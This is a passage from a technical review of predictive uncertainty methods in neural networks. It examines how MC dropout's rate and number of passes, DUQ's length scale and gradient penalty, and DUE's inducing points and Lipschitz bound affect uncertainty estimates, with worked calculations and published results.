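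They also make the stronger claim that a network with dropout before every weight layer is equivalent to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process, a stack of Gaussian processes in which each one's output is the next one's input. If the approximation were close, MC dropout should become more uncertain farther from the training data, as Gaussian processes usually do.

### How the rate sets the scale

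A calculation with one linear unit, made up for illustration, shows what the dropout rate does to the spread. Suppose weight times input equals 2. With rescaled dropout the output is $2/(1-p)$ with probability $1-p$ and 0 otherwise. The mean is 2 whatever the rate, and the variance is

$$(1-p)\left(\frac{2}{1-p}\right)^2 - 2^2 = \frac{4p}{1-p}.$$

The variance is 0.44 at $p = 0.1$ and 4 at $p = 0.5$, which is nine times as large, even though the weight and the input are the same.

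In practice the weight would not stay the same, because training takes the masks into account. Suppose the unit learns a weight $w$ from one example with input 1 and target 2. Its expected squared error is

$$(w-2)^2 + w^2\,\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is lowest at $w = 2(1-p)$. The trained unit's variance is then $4p(1-p)$.

| Dropout rate | Variance with the weight fixed at 2 | Variance after training with dropout |
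|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

Training offsets part of the effect, and a larger network can offset more. If 100 units each contribute 0.02 to the output of 2, the fluctuations from their independent masks largely cancel, and the variance at $p = 0.5$ falls from 4 to 0.04. This may be why Gal and Ghahramani found almost the same uncertainty at rates of 0.1 and 0.2 once their networks had converged on a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Early in training, the lower rate gave less uncertainty.

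The variance also grows with the square of the output. If weight times input is 4 instead of 2, every value in the fixed-weight column is four times as large. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, show in theory and experiment that the uncertainty depends on both the dropout rate and the value the network is trying to estimate. The dependence on that value is awkward for a measure of epistemic uncertainty, since a large output isn't evidence of missing data.

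It does help explain two results that seem to conflict. On the carbon dioxide data, Gal and Ghahramani saw uncertainty increase beyond the end of the record in a network with ReLU units, whose activations can grow without limit. With tanh units, whose activations level off, the uncertainty stayed bounded. They attribute this to the different Gaussian processes that the two networks approximate, but the growth of the activations would also produce it. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) left a gap in the middle of the training data, where the activations have no particular reason to grow. They fitted a wavy curve with 15, 50 or 150 points, using two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network both became less certain in the gap, but the spread from MC dropout stayed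 nearly constant across the whole range. In a two-dimensional test with 10,000 training points, MC dropout again showed no extra uncertainty in the region without data, although its errors there were large.

The experiments used small networks and a single dropout rate, and Djupskås and colleagues say that more experiments are needed before anyone rejects the method. Still, the results are evidence against treating the link to Gaussian processes as a guarantee.

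### More data and the same spread

At a fixed dropout rate, the spread of the predictions need not shrink as data accumulate. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that duplicating the whole training set leaves the distribution of dropout predictions unchanged. Duplication doesn't change the average training loss, so the best weights stay the same, and the dropout masks don't depend on the data.

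In the one-weight example at $p = 0.5$, the trained output has a standard deviation of 1 no matter how many times the data point is repeated. Bayesian inference with a weak prior would give a standard deviation of about 0.1 after 100 copies, if they were treated as independent observations, each with noise of standard deviation 1. This failure to shrink matters in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and should stop exploring an option after trying it often enough.

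Osband and colleagues call their lemma "somewhat contrived". New data usually differ from old data and can change the weights, so the lemma shows only that the spread need not shrink as data are added. When Valdenegro-Toro compared methods on training sets of increasing size, the uncertainty from MC dropout seemed to stay the same for fitting a sine curve but fell for classifying the two moons dataset.

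### Doubts about the Bayesian reading

Another objection, made in *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018), is that the KL divergence in the variational argument is undefined. It is defined only if $q$ gives zero probability to every set that has zero probability under the prior. Dropout puts all of $q$'s probability on a finite set of points, one for each mask, and a Gaussian prior gives any such set zero probability.

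One earlier repair blurs each point into a very narrow Gaussian, and another restricts the prior and $q$ to a fine grid of values. Hron and colleagues prove that both lead to the same objective in the limit, after subtracting a constant that grows to infinity but doesn't depend on the weights. Dropout training therefore stays the same, but its objective no longer gives a lower bound on how probable the model makes the data. Using the objective to choose prior settings such as the length scale may then work badly, and they suggest this could be why researchers have had to find those settings by grid search on validation data.

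Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, test MC dropout's approximation on a problem with a known answer. Their model has ten weights, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ dropout masks, each giving one possible function. None of these is the true function, so the approximation gives the true function zero probability, and its KL divergence from the exact posterior is infinite. The Gaussian approximations they tried had divergences between 0.8 and 4.2.

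A deep ensemble would also fail this test, because its members are a finite set of points too. A problem more specific to dropout is that all its points come from one trained set of weights, with some of those weights set to zero. The exact posterior in this example has a single peak, but dropout always gives many, at positions unrelated to what the data leave uncertain. Le Folgoc and colleagues conclude that MC dropout is "essentially non-Bayesian".

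They also offer a more charitable reading, in which the masks are part of the prior and express a belief that many weights are zero. *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) develops a similar view and uses it to answer Osband's objection. If the dropout rate is part of the prior, it would naturally stay fixed as data arrive. This makes the theory more consistent, but it doesn't change the spread, so it doesn't help a user who wants uncertainty to fall with more data.

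### Learning the rate from the data

A more practical reply is to adjust the dropout rate to the data. The simplest way is to try several rates, keep the one with the best validation likelihood, and repeat the search as the dataset grows. This takes far more computation when each layer has its own rate, since even five candidate rates in four layers make 625 combinations.

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, learn the rates by gradient descent along with the weights. When the rate can vary, the KL term for a layer with $K$ input units is, up to constants,

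$$\frac{l^2(1-p)}{2}\lVert M\rVert^2 - K\,\mathcal H(p), \qquad \mathcal H(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The entropy $\mathcal H(p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, so this term pushes the rate towards 0.5, and more strongly in wide layers. The training loss pushes the rate down, because random masks make the fit worse. The objective divides the KL term by $N$, so the push towards 0.5 weakens as the dataset grows, and the rate can fall towards zero.

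Gradient descent also needs the mask to change smoothly with $p$, which zeros and ones do not. The method therefore replaces them with values between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\Big[\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\Big]\right),$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $t$ is a small constant such as 0.1, and the unit keeps the fraction $1-\tilde z$ of its activation. At $p = 0.1$, a draw of $u = 0.95$ gives $\tilde z \approx 0.999$ and drops the unit almost completely, while $u = 0.5$ gives practically zero and keeps it.

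The learned rates behaved roughly as the theory predicts. On noisy points from a straight line, they were near 0.5 in every layer with 10 training points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic uncertainty fell. That is a small drop in the rates for a thousandfold increase in data, though the networks were large, with three layers of 1,024 units. On MNIST, the rates in the first two layers went to zero as the training set grew, and accuracy matched that of hand-tuned dropout at 98.6%. When the task was to label each pixel of road scenes, the learned rates gave an overlap score of 67.4, against 67.2 for a hand-tuned rate of 0.2, and better calibration. The main gain over a well-tuned rate was therefore the time saved on tuning.

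In their regression tests, Gal and colleagues still tuned the constant in the length scale by hand for each dataset, using validation performance. Osband and colleagues accept that learning the rate improves the approximation, but note that there is no guarantee about the remaining error or how fast it shrinks. *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation* (2021) proposes another automatic way to find the rate, and observes that most applications either set the rate arbitrarily, often to 0.5, or run a grid search.

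### Where the dropout layers go

In the variational argument, dropout comes before every weight layer. Image classifiers often have it only before the last layer, which is how Gal and Ghahramani set up their MNIST network. With this placement, an image's features are the same in every pass and only the final layer varies. If an unfamiliar image has the same features as a familiar one, both get the same uncertainty.

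Other papers place dropout in different layers. Djupskås and colleagues put it only on the hidden layers, reasoning that dropping one of a few inputs would disrupt the data and that noise in the output layer would make the uncertainty harder to interpret. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) adds a dropout layer after every batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations. For road scenes, an earlier grid search had favoured dropout in the middle layers, but Concrete Dropout learned high rates in the second and last layers and near-zero rates in the first and middle ones. Its rate for the input layer fell to practically zero on all the regression datasets. But on small training sets the first layer's rate stayed above zero, so Gal and colleagues advise against removing dropout there in advance.

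### Which rates work

Published dropout rates differ by a factor of a hundred. Gal and Ghahramani used 0.005 and 0.05 for regression networks with 50 hidden units, and 0.5 for the MNIST classifier. Benchmarks that include MC dropout at both 0.1 and 0.5 are in effect testing two different methods.

Studies disagree about how much the dropout rate matters. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) reports that performance on ImageNet was extremely sensitive to the rate. Even 0.1 performed badly, and the experiments used 0.05. On CIFAR-10, 0.1 worked best for every architecture. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a rate of 0.01 left a gap of 10.3 percentage points between training and test accuracy, a sign of overfitting, and 0.1 reduced the gap to 1.4. By contrast, *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tested rates from 0.1 to 0.9, with ten trained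 models for each, and found that rates up to 0.7 had little effect on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Rates of 0.2 to 0.3 generally did well.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the use of different scores. The 2019 results concern accuracy and log likelihood, whereas the 2022 comparison used a threshold-free measure. In the one-unit calculation with a fixed weight, changing the dropout rate multiplies every input's variance by the same factor, which changes the likelihood but not the ranking of inputs by variance.

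In trained networks, the order does change somewhat. *Dropout Prediction Uncertainty Estimation Using Neuron Activation Strength* (2021) compared the uncertainties from separately trained models on four tasks, using 100 passes each, and found that they agreed less when the dropout rates were further apart. The rate that gave the best agreement also differed between datasets.

The choice of dropout rate also depends on what the experimenter tunes for. The search on astronomical spectra varied dropout rate and weight decay together and found a clear peak in accuracy at dropout rates between 8% and 18%. The final choice, 12.5%, had the highest accuracy. This is a sensible way to choose a classifier, but the most accurate rate does not necessarily give the best uncertainty estimates.

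### How many passes

More passes reduce the sampling error. If the predictions from single passes have standard deviation $s$, the mean of $T$ passes has a standard error of $s/\sqrt T$. The variance estimate is noisier, with a relative standard error of about $\sqrt{2/(T-1)}$ for roughly normal predictions.

| Passes | Error of the mean, as a share of $s$ | Relative error of the variance |
|---|---|---|
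| 10 | 32% | 47% |
| 100 | 10% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 4% |

Gal and Ghahramani drew their regression figures with 1,000 passes but considered ten enough for a reasonable estimate. Ten passes are adequate for estimating the mean but give only a rough ranking of inputs by uncertainty, because two inputs with the same true spread can easily get estimates of it that differ by half. Gal and colleagues used 10,000 passes to evaluate regression.

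The variance estimate is also slightly too low on average when there are few passes. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), like Gal and Ghahramani, divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of passes, $T$, which underestimates the variance by 10% with ten passes and by 1% with 100. Dividing by $T-1$ instead removes the bias.

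The $T$ passes can run in parallel, so they need not take longer than one, but the computation grows in proportion to $T$. If dropout comes only before the last layer, the network needs to compute the features only once, and the extra passes add very little computation. More passes do not correct a badly chosen rate, because they only make the estimate of the spread produced by that rate and the weights more precise.

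### Dropout added only at prediction time

MC dropout requires a network trained with dropout. Switching dropout on only at prediction time is a different method, because the variational argument depends on the training loss including the random masks. Without them, the training loss does not penalize weights that make the output sensitive to missing units. In the one-weight example at $p = 0.5$, the unit's variance is 4 if it was trained without dropout and 1 if it was trained with it.

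Training without dropout isn't always worse. Djupskås and colleagues pooled the predictions of networks trained from several random seeds, once with dropout in training and once without. Both versions became more uncertain where data were missing, and the uncertainty of the version trained without dropout was closer in shape to that of the Bayesian methods. Pooling improved on a single network because networks trained from different seeds differed most in their predictions where data were missing. The pooled method is therefore partly a deep ensemble and takes as much computation to train as one.

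## DUQ and the choice of length scale and gradient penalty

Unlike deep ensembles and MC dropout, DUQ makes a single prediction, and it measures uncertainty as the distance from the input's features to the nearest class centre. Van Amersfoort and colleagues single out the length scale and the weight of a gradient penalty as particularly important hyperparameters.

### From features to a kernel value

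An ordinary classifier ends in a softmax layer, which turns the network's outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. DUQ removes this layer. The rest of the network, $f_\theta$, maps an input $x$ to $d$ features. Each class $c$ has its own weight matrix $W_c$, with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, and its own centre $e_c$, a vector of $n$ numbers. DUQ multiplies the features by $W_c$ and converts the distance between the result and the centre into a kernel value between 0 and 1:

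$$K_c(x) = \exp\left[-\frac{\frac{1}{n}\lVert W_c f_\theta(x) - e_c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the length scale. The value is 1 at the centre and approaches 0 far away. The model predicts the class with the largest kernel value, and that value is also its confidence. Because each class has its own matrix, one class can ignore a feature that another class needs.

Suppose the mean squared distance to the nearest centre (the numerator of the fraction) is 0.02. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the exponent is $-0.02/0.02 = -1$ and the kernel value is 0.37. With $\sigma = 0.3$, the exponent is $-0.02/0.18 \approx -0.11$ and the kernel value is 0.89. The same features therefore look rather unfamiliar at $\sigma = 0.1$ and familiar at $\sigma = 0.3$.

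Changing the length scale $\sigma$ on a trained model wouldn't change its AUROC, because the inputs would stay in the same order of uncertainty. The length scale affects the AUROC only through training, where it changes which features the network learns.

### The loss and the class centres

LeCun and colleagues used a kernel-based output layer in a convolutional network in 1998, but researchers soon switched to softmax because the kernel layer's gradients became too small to learn from and its centres were unstable. Van Amersfoort and colleagues address the small gradients with a different loss and the unstable centres with a different way of updating them.

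The loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, where $y_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

$$L = -\sum_c \big[\,y_c \log K_c + (1-y_c)\log(1-K_c)\,\big].$$

If the kernel value is 0.9 for the true class and 0.2 and 0.1 for two others, the loss is $0.11 + 0.22 + 0.11 \approx 0.43$. The kernel values don't have to add up to 1, so they can all be close to zero for an input that fits none of the classes, whereas softmax probabilities over the known classes add up to 1 for any input.

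For the true class, the loss term $-\log K_c$ is the mean squared distance divided by $2\sigma^2$. A mean squared distance of 0.02 gives a loss of 1 at $\sigma = 0.1$ but only 0.11 at $\sigma = 0.3$, so a short length scale pulls the training examples into tighter clusters.

The loss also shows why DUQ's confidence isn't a pure measure of epistemic uncertainty. If an image is equally likely to belong to either of two classes, the expected loss is lowest when both kernel values are 0.5. An unfamiliar image some distance from every centre can get the same confidence. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained DUQ on two overlapping classes and found it less certain in the overlap. They say they have no formal way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

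Gradient descent trains the backbone and the matrices, but the centres follow a moving average. After each training step, on a small batch containing $n_c$ examples of class $c$, the update is

$$N_c \leftarrow \gamma N_c + (1-\gamma)\,n_c, \qquad m_c \leftarrow \gamma m_c + (1-\gamma)\sum_i W_c f_\theta(x_i), \qquad e_c = \frac{m_c}{N_c},$$

where the sum runs over those $n_c$ examples. The decay $\gamma$ is usually between 0.99 and 0.999. At 0.99 a batch loses half its influence after about 70 steps, and at 0.999 after about 700, so the centres move slowly.

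The loss also pushes examples away from the centres of other classes, so the centres drift further apart at every step unless weight decay stops them. Changing the weight decay in DUQ can therefore affect whether the centres settle, as well as how much the network overfits.

### Feature collapse

The loss puts training examples near the centres of their classes, but it doesn't determine where other inputs go. A network may map an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one, which is called feature collapse. No distance computed from those features can show that the input is unfamiliar.

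Feature collapse can happen because a classifier can often discard information without becoming less accurate. Van Amersfoort and colleagues give an example with two input variables, both usually within a few units of zero, where the label depends only on the sign of the first, apart from a little noise. The best classifier ignores the second variable, so it treats an input of (1, 1000) like any other input with a first value of 1, although nothing like it appears in the training data.

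Whether the model should flag this input depends on what the second variable means. A value of 1000 is alarming if the variable is a medical measurement, but the classifier is right to ignore it if the variable is the temperature on a distant planet. These cases can't be told apart from the training labels, so any method that makes the network sensitive to all its inputs adds its own assumption about which inputs matter. Such a method may also reduce accuracy somewhat, because the network has to represent changes that are irrelevant to the classes.

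### The two-sided gradient penalty

DUQ's remedy is to add a term to the loss that depends on how quickly the sum of the kernel values changes with the input:

$$\lambda\left[\Big\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c \Big\rVert^2 - 1\right]^2.$$

The penalty is zero when the gradient has length 1 and grows if the gradient is shorter or longer. A one-sided version, $\lambda\max(0, \lVert\nabla_x\sum_c K_c\rVert^2 - 1)$, penalises only gradients longer than 1.

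| Length of the gradient | Two-sided penalty | One-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1\lambda$ | 0 |
| 0.5 | $0.56\lambda$ | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | $9\lambda$ | $3\lambda$ |

The one-sided penalty makes the function smooth but doesn't stop it from mapping different inputs to the same place, since even a constant function is smooth. On the two moons dataset, DUQ without a penalty was confident in regions far from the data, and the one-sided penalty didn't help. With the two-sided penalty, DUQ was confident only near the data.

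A simplified case with one input, one feature and one class shows how the penalty could prevent collapse. The steepest slope of the kernel, as a function of the feature, is about $0.61/\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0.1$ this is 6.1, so the gradient with respect to the input can reach 1 only if the feature changes by at least 0.16 per unit of input. A feature that doesn't change with the input can't meet this requirement. At $\sigma = 0.3$ the minimum rises to 0.49, so with a longer length scale the same penalty requires a more sensitive feature.

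The argument is much weaker when the input has many dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and the gradient of a single sum points in only one direction in that space. The penalty doesn't constrain the 3,071 directions perpendicular to it, where the features could still collapse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out this gap, call their explanation "speculative" and say more work is needed to explain why the penalty seems to help.

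A real guarantee against collapse would be a bi-Lipschitz constraint. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, define it as

$$L_1\lVert x-y\rVert \le \lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert \le L_2\lVert x-y\rVert$$

for all inputs $x$ and $y$, with $L_1$ greater than zero. The left-hand inequality rules out collapse, because different inputs must have different features. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi note that a penalty like DUQ's gives no bounds on $L_1$ or $L_2$, and that the trained network may not be bi-Lipschitz at all. Checking afterwards is hard too, since estimating the two constants is NP-hard.

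Van Amersfoort and colleagues penalise the gradient of the sum of kernel values because this worked best in practice. They also tried penalising the gradient of the features themselves, but calculating it exactly for a vector of features takes a lot of computation, so they estimated it from random projections. The estimates were noisy. This penalty gave good uncertainty on two moons, though not consistently, and unsatisfactory results on larger datasets. A reversible network, which can't lose information, also did well on two moons, but it needed too much memory for images, and they couldn't get both good accuracy and good uncertainty from it.

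### How the original experiments set the two values

Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the length scale with the gradient penalty switched off. They tried length scales up to 1 and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy, which was 0.1 on both FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. This procedure uses no out-of-distribution (OOD) data, so it can't leak information from the OOD test.

But it may not find the best length scale for detecting unfamiliar inputs, as they acknowledge. On two moons, for example, accuracy didn't depend on the length scale, but the uncertainty looked right only with a small value, between 0.05 and 0.5. Choosing the length scale with the penalty off also ignores how the two settings interact.

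Accuracy can't be used to choose the penalty weight $\lambda$, because it tends to fall as $\lambda$ rises. For the model trained on FashionMNIST and tested against MNIST, the DUQ paper chose $\lambda$ using a third dataset, NotMNIST, which contains images of letters. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs.

| Penalty weight | Accuracy | AUROC against NotMNIST (for tuning) | AUROC against MNIST (the test) |
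|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.933 ± 0.009 | 0.948 ± 0.004 |
| 0.05 | 92.4% | 0.946 ± 0.018 | 0.955 ± 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 92.4% | 0.938 ± 0.002 | 0.948 ± 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 92.2% | 0.945 ± 0.019 | 0.944 ± 0.011 |
| 0.3 | 92.3% | 0.944 ± 0.013 | 0.941 ± 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 92.0% | 0.946 ± 0.014 | 0.932 ± 0.009 |
| 1.0 | 91.9% | 0.945 ± 0.018 | 0.934 ± 0.006 |

On NotMNIST, which is used for tuning, five of the six non-zero weights are within 0.002 of one another, far less than the spread between runs. Weights of 0.05 and 0.5 tie for best, but 0.5 does clearly worse on MNIST, at 0.932. Van Amersfoort and colleagues consider this tuning procedure reasonable because 0.05 is also the best weight for MNIST. Using accuracy to break the tie would favour 0.05, but the paper doesn't describe a tie-break.

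The procedure doesn't formally use MNIST to choose the hyperparameters. However, the experimenter still needs unfamiliar data that resembles the test data, and both of these datasets consist of small greyscale characters. Van Amersfoort and colleagues caution that hyperparameters chosen with a third dataset won't always work as well on the test data as they did here.

For CIFAR-10 they set $\lambda$ to 0.5, the value for which DUQ's uncertainty best separated correctly classified validation images from misclassified ones. This method is cleaner because it needs no unfamiliar data, and anyone with a validation set can use it. But many errors come from ambiguous images, so it partly rewards detecting aleatoric uncertainty. They report that the values of $\lambda$ it selected also worked well for OOD detection, but they give CIFAR-10 scores only for 0 and 0.5, so readers can't check how closely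 the two criteria agree.

### The original scores

| Method | FashionMNIST against MNIST, AUROC | CIFAR-10 against SVHN, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DUQ with the penalty | 0.955 | 0.927 ± 0.013 |
| DUQ without the penalty | 0.948 | 0.861 ± 0.032 |
| Single softmax network | 0.843 | 0.906 ± 0.007 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.861 | 0.933 ± 0.008 |

On FashionMNIST, DUQ beat the ensemble by 0.094. The gradient penalty added only 0.007 of that, so the kernel output and its loss must account for most of the lead. An earlier method that measures distances in the feature space of an ordinary softmax network had scored 0.942, also well above the ensemble, although its tuning relied on unfamiliar data.

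DUQ needed the gradient penalty on CIFAR-10. Without it, DUQ did worse than a single softmax network, and its results varied a lot between runs. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that images within a CIFAR-10 class differ more from one another, which makes the network more likely to collapse them onto the class centre. The penalty lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2% and makes training several times slower.

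A second test mixed the familiar and unfamiliar images, rejected those with the most uncertain predictions, and counted every remaining prediction on an unfamiliar image as an error. DUQ again beat the ensemble on FashionMNIST, even though the ensemble classified FashionMNIST images more accurately (93.6% against 92.4%). On CIFAR-10 the two performed about equally.

Anyone repeating these tests has to be careful with batch normalisation. If the network rescales its activations using the test batch's statistics, those statistics reveal when a batch contains only unfamiliar images. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used the training set's statistics instead, and warn that using the test batch's makes the task artificially easy.

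A bigger obstacle to replication is that the paper gives two learning-rate schedules for CIFAR-10. The schedule in the main text multiplies the rate by 0.2 after 25 and 50 epochs, while the one in the appendix divides it by 10 every 25 epochs. From the stated starting rate of 0.05, the first gives 0.01 and then 0.002, and the second gives 0.005 and then 0.0005, so the rates in the last third of training differ by a factor of four. The published code may show which schedule produced the scores, but someone working from the paper alone has to guess or try both.

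### Training with few examples or many classes

Later users often had to change DUQ to make it train. In *Exploring the Limits of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Low-Shot Settings*, Valdenegro-Toro (2021) trained it on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with 1 to 5,000 images per class. With few images, the moving-average centres were unstable and training didn't converge, so Valdenegro-Toro learned the centres by gradient descent instead.

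One possible reason is that the centres get too few updates. With ten images in each of ten classes and batches of 64, an epoch has only two steps, so 100 epochs have 200 steps. With a decay of 0.999, the starting values would still keep about 82% of their weight after training.

The evidence on the modified DUQ's epistemic uncertainty is mixed, although Valdenegro-Toro considers it excellent. The modified DUQ was the least confident of the methods when data were scarce. However, its calibration error was unstable at some training set sizes, and its entropy peaked at around 50 images per class rather than at one, where epistemic uncertainty should be highest.

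DUQ is also hard to train on datasets with many classes. In *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022) tried it on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,000, but at first could not train a model of reasonable quality. They attributed the failure to the gradient penalty and replaced it with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. They also had to balance the length scale, the decay of the centres and the learning rate, so they began by training only DUQ's output layer on top of an already trained network. After careful tuning, they trained the whole model.

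| Training data and unfamiliar data | Ensemble of five, AUROC | DUQ, output layer only | DUQ, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.829 ± 0.009 | 0.836 ± 0.040 | 0.887 ± 0.063 |
| CIFAR-100, LSUN (photos of scenes) | 0.865 ± 0.008 | 0.872 ± 0.021 | 0.908 ± 0.067 |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-O (other classes) | 0.519 | 0.673 | 0.714 |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-R (artistic versions) | 0.844 | 0.574 | 0.733 |

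The fully trained DUQ beat the ensemble in three of the four tests, but on CIFAR-100 its scores varied several times as much between the three random seeds. The spreads were 0.063 and 0.067, large enough that one run could reverse the ranking. The tests also used a modified version of DUQ, so they don't show how the original penalty would have performed.

Kotelevskii and colleagues also used a larger network, ResNet-50 rather than ResNet-18, so the number of classes may not be the only cause of the failure. But having many classes does cause problems for DUQ. With 512 features and centres of length 512, each class matrix has 262,144 weights, which makes 2.6 million for ten classes and 262 million for 1,000. With 1,000 classes, at least 87% have no example in a batch of 128 images, so their centres don't move on that step.

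### The same values in a 2026 benchmark

The *probly* library's benchmark of November 2026 fixes DUQ's centres at length 512, its length scale at 0.1, its decay at 0.999 and its penalty weight at 0.5. These are the original CIFAR-10 settings, but Hofman and colleagues train for 200 epochs instead of 75, start at a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.05, and use five times the weight decay.

In their CIFAR-10 results, DUQ has a slightly lower AUROC than a single softmax network, at 0.857 against 0.872 for near OOD data (CIFAR-100) and 0.902 against 0.912 averaged over four far OOD datasets. The far OOD gap is within the spread between runs. In the original paper, DUQ's AUROC was 0.021 higher than the single network's. The OOD datasets in the two comparisons only partly overlap, so the copied settings may not explain the reversal. But weight decay helps hold DUQ's centres in place, and there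 is no particular reason to expect a penalty weight chosen for one training recipe to suit another.

The active learning results show that DUQ can fail badly on other kinds of data. On CIFAR-10, its average accuracy over the rounds was 0.824, between the single network's best score of 0.815 and the ensemble's 0.843. On a table of measurements of handwritten letters, with 26 classes, it was 0.202, compared with 0.934 for a plain network given randomly chosen examples. Scarce data can't fully explain this, because the training set grew from 1,000 to 11,000 examples and a model that recovered along the way would have a much higher average. Three other methods also scored below 0.3 on this dataset, so the problem isn't unique to DUQ. The score of 0.202 mostly reflects a classifier that failed to train, so it gives little information about how well DUQ's distances measure uncertainty.

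## DUE and the choice of inducing points and Lipschitz bound

DUQ's gradient penalty is slow to compute and hard to optimise, and its binary loss works only for classification. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced DUE to avoid these problems. DUE limits the network's weights instead of penalising its gradient, and it puts an approximate Gaussian process on the features instead of measuring their distance to class centres. Its two main new settings are the number of inducing points, which sets the size of the approximation, and the Lipschitz bound, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances.

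### Gaussian processes and inducing points

In a Gaussian process, the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

$$k(x,x') = s\,\exp\left[-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2l^2}\right],$$

where $s$ is the variance before any data arrive and $l$ is the length scale. After one noisy observation at $x_1$, the variance of the function at a new input $x$ is

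$$s - \frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{s+\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. With $s = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, this is 0.01 at $x_1$ itself, 0.64 one length scale away and practically 1 three length scales away. Far from the data, the model returns to the uncertainty it started with.

With $n$ training examples, the exact calculation inverts an $n \times n$ matrix, which takes time proportional to $n^3$. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, this takes on the order of $10^{14}$ operations. Inducing points avoid this by summarising the dataset with $m$ artificial inputs, with $m$ much smaller than $n$. The model keeps a Gaussian distribution $q(U)$ over the function's values $U$ at these points, and training adjusts both the distribution and the points' locations. The time then grows as $m^2n$, which for CIFAR-10 is about 5 million operations with ten inducing points.

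The training objective is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is the expected log-likelihood of the labels minus the KL divergence of $q(U)$ from the prior. It has the same two parts as the variational objective for MC dropout, but here the approximate distribution is over function values instead of weights.

### Why the training objective favours feature collapse

Pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two images are. Deep kernel learning therefore applies the kernel to a network's features, as $k(f(x), f(x'))$, and trains the network and the Gaussian process together. Ober and colleagues found that this method gives poor uncertainty estimates and can overfit more than ordinary training. Van Amersfoort and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective.

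For regression with $N$ targets $y$, the log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

$$\log p(y) = -\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\log\big|v(K+rI)\big|}_{\text{complexity}} \;-\; \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2v}\,y^\top (K+rI)^{-1}y}_{\text{data fit}},$$

where $K$ contains the kernel values between training examples, $v$ is the overall scale and $r$ is the noise relative to that scale. Setting the derivative with respect to $v$ to zero gives $v = y^\top(K+rI)^{-1}y/N$, and the data-fit term then equals $N/2$ whatever the features are. After that, the network can raise the likelihood only through the complexity term. The determinant in that term shrinks as the examples' features move together, because the rows of $K$ become more alike.

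A hypothetical calculation with two training examples illustrates the size of the effect. It sets $r = 0.01$ and increases the kernel value between the examples from 0 (far apart) to 1 (identical features).

| Kernel value between the examples | Determinant of $K+rI$ | Change in log-likelihood, equal targets | Change in log-likelihood, opposite targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | +0.54 | −0.54 |
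| 0.9 | 0.21 | +1.43 | −1.43 |
| 1 | 0.02 | +2.65 | −2.65 |

Merging examples with equal targets improves the objective, but merging examples with opposite targets worsens it, because the increase in the best scale $v$ outweighs the decrease in the determinant. In a classifier, this would squeeze each class together while keeping the classes apart.

The likelihood contains only training examples, so the argument doesn't directly establish where the network maps unfamiliar inputs. But a network that maps a class's examples close together discards the differences between them, so an unfamiliar input that differs from the class only in those respects is mapped there too. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show this with two clusters of points in a plane, where an unconstrained network collapsed the plane onto a line and moved a marked point from an empty region onto one of the classes. Their informal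 proof covers exact Gaussian processes. They extend it to inducing points because the ELBO approaches the true likelihood when there are enough inducing points, though DUE uses only ten on CIFAR-10.

### Residual connections and spectral normalisation

DUE's remedy has two parts. The first is a residual network, whose blocks add their input back to their output, $f(x) = x + g(x)$. The second is a limit $c$ on the Lipschitz constant of $g$, the most it can stretch any distance. By the triangle inequality,

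$$(1-c)\lVert x-y\rVert \le \lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert \le (1+c)\lVert x-y\rVert.$$

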